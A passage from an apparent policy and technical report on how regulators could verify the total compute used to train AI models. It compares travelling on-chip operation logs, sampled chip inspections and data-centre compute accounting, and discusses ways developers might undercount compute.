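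A checkpoint's size depends on the number of parameters and not on the amount of training, so a checkpoint from the tenth step would be as large as one from the last. The file also contains the step number, which can be used to calculate the total compute if it is accurate. For example, if the run had reached step 249,000, with 67 million tokens in each step, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens would give 10^26 operations. But a chip that loads the file can't check the step number, because the training software writes it as an ordinary number and the file contains no evidence that chips performed those steps.

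The step number can also mislead even when everyone is honest. Developers often restart the count at zero for a new stage, such as fine-tuning. The count also misses repeated work, such as the replays and rollbacks that made up about 4.5% of the steps computed for *Gemini 2.5*.

The quality of a model gives a rough indication of how much training its weights have had, because more training usually makes a model better. But data and training methods also affect quality. McCandlish's remark that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute suggests that such guesses can be far off.

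Loading a checkpoint is routine. In the example layout, where the replicas split the optimiser data among them, each chip's part of the 14 TB checkpoint is only about 430 MB. The chip reads this into memory as it would any other data. If the new cluster has a different number of chips, the software can divide the checkpoint differently. Copying the whole checkpoint between clusters takes about 19 minutes at 100 gigabits a second.

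Chips can also get the state of a run without a saved file. For the first Gemini models, Google kept spare copies of the state in the chips' memory, and after a failure the system recovered from an intact copy. Patel and colleagues describe software that freezes a whole job and moves it to another machine. Microsoft used it in training its Phi-3 model on 1,024 H100s. The software moves the job's memory but leaves the hardware counters on the old machine.

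### Four clusters in turn

Suppose the example model trains on four clusters in turn, and each cluster performs 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The first two use the same kind of chip as before. The last two use newer chips that do 10^15 useful operations a second, two and a half times as many as the older ones.

| Cluster | Chips | Days | Operations by each chip | Model's total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
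| First | 32,768 | 22 | 7.6 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Second | 16,384 | 44 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Third | 8,192 | 35 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Fourth | 16,384 | 18 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 10^26 |

The chips in the second and fourth clusters finish with the same operation count, in jobs of the same size, but the model's total is 5 × 10^25 operations after the second cluster and 10^26 after the fourth. A program on the fourth cluster could correctly count all 16,384 chips, multiply by its own chip's operation count and get 2.5 × 10^25. Further measurement on that cluster could not reveal the other three-quarters, because those operations took place before its part of the run began.

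By then the first cluster's chips could be running another customer's work or be out of use. The fourth cluster's chips may not have existed when training started. The checkpoint provides the chain of messages that Chandy and Misra's theorem requires, but it contains no trustworthy count of operations.

One ordinary reason to move a model like this is better hardware. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google's 2023 training chip peaks at 459 trillion 16-bit operations a second and its 2025 successor at 2,307 trillion, so moving halfway through a long project could shorten the rest considerably. Douillard points out that new chips do not arrive everywhere at once. A cloud contract may also end before the training does, or another provider may offer a lower price for the next stage.

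Different stages of training also suit different machines. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a single job that has become a range of workloads, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Microsoft's network connects several generations of supercomputers so that customers can run each workload where it fits. The fastest chip for pre-training may not be the best value for reinforcement learning, where memory speed limits how fast a model can generate answers.

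Sometimes a different company runs the next stage of training. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by applying reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. More than 800 machines generated answers, and a separate set of chips updated the weights. Epoch AI reports that generating the answers used four times as much compute as updating the weights. The chips that updated the weights therefore did about a fifth of the computation in that stage, and none of the computation in Alibaba's earlier training.

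### Compute that arrives as data

A model can also benefit from earlier computation without inheriting any weights. Suppose a trillion-parameter model writes 10^13 tokens of text and its developer keeps the best tenth to train a new model. Writing the text takes

2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 operations,

which is twice the European threshold. The new model's chips receive 10^12 tokens, or about 4 TB at four bytes each. A collection of human writing with the same number of tokens would take up the same space, and so would synthetic text from which the developer had thrown nothing away. The chips process all three in the same way. The first would add 2 × 10^25 operations to the model's total under the European rules if the text was private, and the human writing would add none.

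Distillation transfers more information per token because the smaller model learns from the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next token. Google used it to train the smallest of the first Gemini models, which had 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, and again for the smaller Gemini 2.5 models. To save space, it stored only a limited number of probabilities for each position. If it kept ten, the stored data would be about ten times as large as the text.

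Because the teacher's output is stored, the teacher can finish producing it long before the smaller model's training begins. A program on the later chips could recognise lists of probabilities and infer that there had been a teacher. It could not work out from them how large the teacher was, let alone how many operations its training took. The European rules leave the teacher's training out of the smaller model's total, but applying them still requires knowing where the data came from.

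### The limits of a cloud provider's records

A cloud company has much more information about a training run than any single chip does. Transformer reports that providers collect data on their customers' chip use and network traffic across all their facilities, so they know who is renting large amounts of compute. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough compute for the most advanced models, even when they combine several sites. They think spreading training over more buildings does not make the main developers hard to monitor.

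That is a convincing answer to who could train a very large model, but it does not give the total compute for any particular model, because a bill covers all of a customer's work.

A provider can also count only the operations run on its own machines. Suppose one company rents out the first two clusters in the four-cluster example, a second rents out the third, and the developer owns the fourth. With perfect records, the first provider could account for 5 × 10^25 operations and the second for 2.5 × 10^25. Their combined records would still miss the quarter of the run done on the developer's own cluster. Developers commonly use several suppliers at this scale. In 2024, Patel and colleagues named Oracle, Crusoe and CoreWeave among the firms working with Microsoft and OpenAI to expand their capacity.

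Transformer suggests that governments could arrange for providers to share information, so that splitting a run between them would not hide it. The providers would then need to know which of their jobs belonged to the same model. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, because the chips used for it exchange updates less often and developers can spread them more widely.

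The developer normally has the full history, since it chose the clusters, paid for them and moved the checkpoints. Its records may be spread across teams and suppliers, but it can at least ask for all of them.

With open-weight models, there may be no such organisation. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and publishes its weights. A second company trains it further with 1.5 × 10^24 operations and publishes the result, and a third adds another 10^24. Training the final model took 1.05 × 10^25 operations in total, but the third company's logs cover less than a tenth of them. Published weights usually come without the optimiser data or the step number, so the third company can calculate the total only if both of the others have released their figures. Nobody can calculate it if the second company has closed and lost its logs.

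## How the total could be assembled from many chips

A developer that has kept all its records can add up a run's total, but anyone else has to take its word for it. Researchers have proposed ways to collect the figures from the hardware, or to check the developer's records against traces the hardware leaves. Each proposal combines what a single chip can record with other information, such as counts from other chips, a record of the whole run or a list of every chip the developer has.

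### Counts that travel with the data

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a protocol for counting operations during a run. It uses flexHEG, the proposal to enclose each chip with a secure processor that can inspect and block the chip's traffic. The secure processor counts its own chip's operations using hardware counters, the code the chip runs or its power use. It also logs the operations done by other chips, with a separate entry for each chip.

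The protocol has four steps:

1. The operator turns every chip off for long enough to clear its memory, so that no results from earlier work remain.
2. When a chip restarts, its secure processor picks a new session identity and starts a log with one entry, its own, set to zero. The entry rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor attaches a copy of its whole log.
4. The processor at the other end adds any chips that are new to its log. For chips already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

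The sum of the entries is the number of operations that could have influenced the data on that chip.

The entries have to stay separate because chips send data back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If the messages contained only a running total, the second chip would return 3,000, and the first would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With a log, the second chip returns two entries, 2,000 and 1,000. The first chip already has the 2,000 entry, so it adds only the 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

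In training, the error from a single running total would grow quickly. Suppose two chips each do 1,000 operations per step and then add each other's total to their own. After one step, both have the correct total, 2,000. After three steps, each has 14,000 instead of 6,000, and after a hundred, each has 2.5 × 10^33 instead of 200,000.

The next table adds a third chip.

| Event | Log on chip A | Log on chip B | Log on chip C |
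|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | B 0 | C 0 |
| A sends its result to B and C | A 2,000 | A 2,000; B 0 | A 2,000; C 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations, C does 500 | A 2,000 | A 2,000; B 1,000 | A 2,000; C 500 |
| B and C send their results to A | A 2,000; B 1,000; C 500 | A 2,000; B 1,000 | A 2,000; C 500 |
| A does 400 more and sends its result to B | A 2,400; B 1,000; C 500 | A 2,400; B 1,000; C 500 | A 2,000; C 500 |
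| Sum of the log at the end | 3,900 | 3,900 | 2,500 |

The three chips have done 3,900 operations, and the logs on A and B each add up to that total. C's log adds up to only 2,500, which is correct for the data on C, because neither B's work nor A's last 400 operations has influenced that data. If a delayed message from C now reached B with the old entry of 2,000 for A, B would keep its own entry of 2,400.

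A chip's log can therefore lag behind the run, though in ordinary training it would not lag far, because every step ends with an all-reduce that would spread the entries through the group. The log also keeps the entries of chips that have left, so replacing faulty servers would not lower the total.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of a million sources would take up about 30 MB. Each entry uses 16 bytes for the session identity and 12 for the count, which comes to 28 MB for a million entries. One more bit per entry marks the type of source and adds almost nothing. Eight bytes would be too few for the count, because a chip's count in the example run would exceed the eight-byte maximum in under 13 hours. Twelve bytes can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28.

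Petrie and Aarne consider a 30 MB log insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. That is reasonable for a whole set of gradients, but the log has to go with every message, and many messages are smaller. In the example run, a chip sends its gradients in pieces of 61 MB and its tensor-parallel results in pieces of 26 MB. The log for 32,768 chips would be 0.9 MB, which would add 1.5% to each gradient piece and 3.5% to each tensor-parallel piece. With a million sources, the log would be bigger than the tensor-parallel piece itself. They suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of a whole group, which would shorten the log.

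Petrie and Aarne favour building the secure processor into the network card, which other companies could modify without the chip designer's full cooperation. But network cards handle traffic between servers, and the tensor-parallel traffic in the example run stays within each server. Either the eight chips in a server would have to share one entry, or the designers would need another way to log traffic on the internal links.

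A chip may keep computing while it sends a long message, so the log at the front of the message would be out of date by the end. The proposed remedy is to add an allowance for those extra operations and stop the message if the chip exceeds it. Receivers keep the highest count instead of adding counts together, so the allowance causes a small fixed error that does not build up.

When data leaves a cluster, the processor can attach a signed certificate containing the full log. This would solve the problem for the model trained on four clusters in turn. The checkpoint would reach the last cluster with a log of 57,344 entries totaling 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and the chips there would add their own entries. By the end of training, the log would be about 2 MB, compared with 14 TB for the checkpoint.

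### Data from outside the system

A developer could still strip the log from a checkpoint and load the weights as ordinary data, which Petrie and Aarne call laundering. To prevent this, the secure processor would record the amount of outside data that came in and its hash, a short code that is calculated from the data and changes if any of the data does. Someone would then have to vouch for the data with that hash.

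An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps tracing the sources of random samples, and sign a statement that people had produced it. The example run reads about 67 TB of text, so sampling is the only practical option. If a model generated some of the text on chips with the same secure processors, that text could come with its own log.

The alternative is to impose a delay, with an auditor or a public blockchain confirming only that the hash had existed for some time. Petrie and Aarne give the example of chips that halt at 10^26 operations and accept unexplained data only after three months. Reaching 10^27 operations would take ten restarts and at least 30 months of waiting, plus another 29 months of training on a cluster like the one in the example run. The delay would slow the developer down but not prevent an undercount, because a model restarted from a three-month-old checkpoint would begin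 with an empty log, and its recorded total would be too low from then on.

For runs that try to cooperate in parallel, Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough. The delay would badly slow chips that exchange gradients at every step, but it would hardly affect sites that synchronise only every few hours, as with DiLoCo.

Even without laundering, the log's total can differ from the legal total. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log may omit work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at writing training examples. If one chip writes 100 samples and sends the best ten, its count includes the work on all 100. But if 100 chips each write and grade one sample, and only ten send theirs, the log includes only a tenth of the work, although the European rules count all of it when the data is private. The log would also include recomputed activations, which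 those rules exclude.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes checking training runs after they have happened. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause its work and copy the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It would also store a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it. The moments must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand.

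Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer would then have to produce the weights that match those hashes.

An inspector cannot infer the total compute from one fragment of the weights. In the example run, a fragment would contain 7.8 billion numbers, and it would be the same size if the run had 16 replicas instead of 256. Shavit notes that an inspector with one fragment doesn't know the values in the other fragments or how many other fragments there are.

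The missing information comes from a training record that the developer has to keep. It contains all the training data in order, a series of checkpoints, and the run's settings, including its random seed. Anyone with a true record can calculate the total as 6 × parameters × tokens. The fragment is there to test whether the record is true. Training is nearly deterministic, so a given record leads to one set of weights, apart from small differences caused by hardware noise. A different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same billions of numbers.

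Inspectors would test the record by picking pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeating the training between them and comparing the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. If the developer of the example run submitted a record with only a sixteenth of the text in each step, repeating a step would probably give noticeably different weights. A test cluster of 512 chips would need about 33 minutes to repeat one step of the example run but more than 15 years to repeat all of it, so inspectors could check only a small part.

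Nobody has yet found a reliable way to rule out forged records. Other researchers had already found ways to fool related methods for proving who trained a model. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, a developer who knows the true record and might spend more compute on a forgery than on the original run. The developer could also present a long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To address this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce from a short seed. This would make compliance harder for a company that starts from someone else's open-weight model, because it would also need the original developer's record.

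Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would need to visit:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × T_m ÷ T

Here s is the number of inspections in each monitoring period. One row of Shavit's results gives 60 inspections a year for a developer with 100,000 chips, using these values:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| H, operations in the run | 1.27 × 10^26 |
| a, operations by one chip in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at its full peak rate) |
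| T, length of the run | 365 days |
| C, chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| f, weight copies saved by one chip in a day | 0.1 |
| T_m, monitoring period | 30 days |
| p, chance of catching the run | 90% |

The run needs about 4,030 chips for a year, so a randomly chosen chip has a 4% chance of having taken part. A chip that saves a copy every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. Multiplying the two gives a 3.8% chance that any one inspection finds evidence of the run. Sixty inspections, or five a month, bring the chance that all of them miss it below 10%.

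The assumption about speed makes the estimate cautious, because at 40% utilisation the run would need about 10,000 chips and 23 inspections would be enough. Another assumption is less favourable, because weights saved before a run crosses the limit don't prove a violation. The developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach 2H, which is 2.54 × 10^26 here. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^26, inspectors would have to set H at 5 × 10^25 and make 152 visits a year.

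The number of inspections also grows with the number of chips. If several owners secretly contributed to one run, each would have used only a small part of its stock, and inspectors would need to sample all their chips as though they belonged to one owner. Shavit estimates that detecting runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 232 inspectors could do this if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

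All this depends on a directory of who owns each chip. Shavit also expects that some chips would be exempt from saving weights, because there is no simple way to separate training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The guarantee would not cover those chips, and at the example run's rate, about 7,900 of them could perform 10^26 operations in a year.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

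*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from a data centre's capacity. The operator would keep a registry of what its chips had done, similar to the workload log that Dean and Larsen propose. Inspectors would verify as much of it as they could, partly by re-running pieces of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then try to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

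Assembling the total from many chips is called compute accounting. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break it down into separate tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work took place as described, that the known clusters did no other large jobs, and that the developer has no clusters they don't know about.

The second task is difficult because utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. They describe three ways to compare declared work with capacity, using power meters and other sensors outside the chips.

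An inspector could count active chip-hours and assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently. The example cluster was active for 69.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer declares 10^26 operations and the inspector assumes 50% utilisation. The declared work would take only 55.6 million chip-hours, leaving 13.9 million unexplained, enough for another 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is more than twice the European threshold, yet the developer has hidden nothing, because its chips actually ran at 40%. If the inspector assumed 40% instead, the figures would match, but a developer that had reached 50% without disclosing it could then hide 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

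The inspector could instead estimate the operations from the chips' power use, but this estimate would include recomputation. If the chips in the example run recomputed all their activations, they executed 1.33 × 10^26 operations, and an inspector who ignored recomputation would find a third more work than the developer declared. If the inspector allowed for that much recomputation, a developer who didn't need to recompute could hide 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules could cap recomputation, though a strict cap would make training less efficient.

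The remaining method compares power use and network traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. It doesn't require converting hours into operations, but a developer might be able to fit the declared work into fewer hours without changing the pattern.

Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors outside the chips are most suitable where it doesn't matter much if a small share of compute goes undeclared. But small shares can add up. If inspectors accounted for 95% of the operations on each of 20 clusters like the one in the example, the missing 5% would add up to another 10^26 operations. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about exempting small data centres, because advances in distributed training could let several sites with about 5,000 chips each carry out one large run.

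They suggest reducing the number of chips that need accounting by dividing some into pods of, say, 128, with outside links too slow for exchanging gradients. A pod could still answer users' questions, since text needs very little bandwidth. In the example run, 128 chips hold exactly one replica. With DiLoCo and rounds of 500 steps, each pod would need only about one gigabit a second on average to share its updates, so the limit on its outside links would have to be well below that.

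Unknown clusters are a bigger gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI searched for large sites using public sources, and governments could probably find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The 7,900 chips that could complete the example run in a year would fall just below that threshold.

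Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect that as dangerous models need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail first. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them and their most important parts.

### What each design needs

The designs differ in what they require from outside the chip and in who gets to see it.

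| | Travelling log | Inspection of sampled chips | Compute accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | Counts from the other chips, and statements about outside data | The developer's training record and a directory of chip owners | Declarations of all large workloads, sensor readings and a list of all clusters |
| Who sees it | The secure processors and anyone who receives the certificate | Inspectors see hashes, and a trusted cluster processes the record | Inspectors see the results of checks, and a trusted cluster processes the code and data |
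| What can stay private | Weights, code and training data, unless an auditor has to inspect the data | The contents of the record | Weights, code and training data |
| If some chips take no part | Their results count as outside data, and the log omits their operations | A run on those chips alone leaves nothing to inspect | Their capacity is missing from the sum |

Only the travelling log would put the total on a chip. The chip would have it because other chips' processors had sent their counts, which is the chain of messages that Chandy and Misra's theorem requires. If someone disconnected the chip from the others, its log would stop at the last message it had received. In the other two designs, no chip ever holds the total. Inspectors calculate it, or put bounds on it, using documents that no chip holds in full.

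The travelling log is also the only method that automatically follows results from job to job. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could claim to use 80% of its compute for serving users when all of it was training one model, or could describe successive parts of a long run as unrelated projects. Ordinary accounting might miss both, but a travelling log would keep a record of the earlier operations attached to the weights. However, the developer would need special hardware on every chip, whereas inspectors could fit power meters to existing chips.

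Privacy depends heavily on the trusted cluster. It must be secure enough for the developer to load its most valuable secrets onto it and for the inspectors to believe the results. Shavit would disconnect it from outside networks and let the developer submit only hashes until a check began. Scher and Thiergart call the need for such shared infrastructure "a tall order" and note that code may be among a government's most sensitive information.

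### Readiness in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware. Physical inspections and the use of cloud companies' billing records are possible now, and chip registries need only engineering work. On-chip operation counting, proof of how a developer trained a model, and verifiable claims from flexHEG still require research and development. H100s already have counters that regulators could use, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a developer who wants to cheat.

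Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power in fine detail. The full system would also need a secure processor, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, and software to describe and check the work of many chips. In 2025 they hoped the system could be ready for large-scale use by 2027, and estimated that deployment would take two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing hardware.

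The equipment for checking declared workloads is also at an early stage. Baker and colleagues list designing suitable sensors, predicting utilisation and detecting forged training records among the unsolved problems. In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues published a design for hashing all the traffic into and out of a data centre, so that inspectors could later compare it with the declared work (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). They had not yet built a demonstration device.

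Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counting, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies had started in April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and early 2034.
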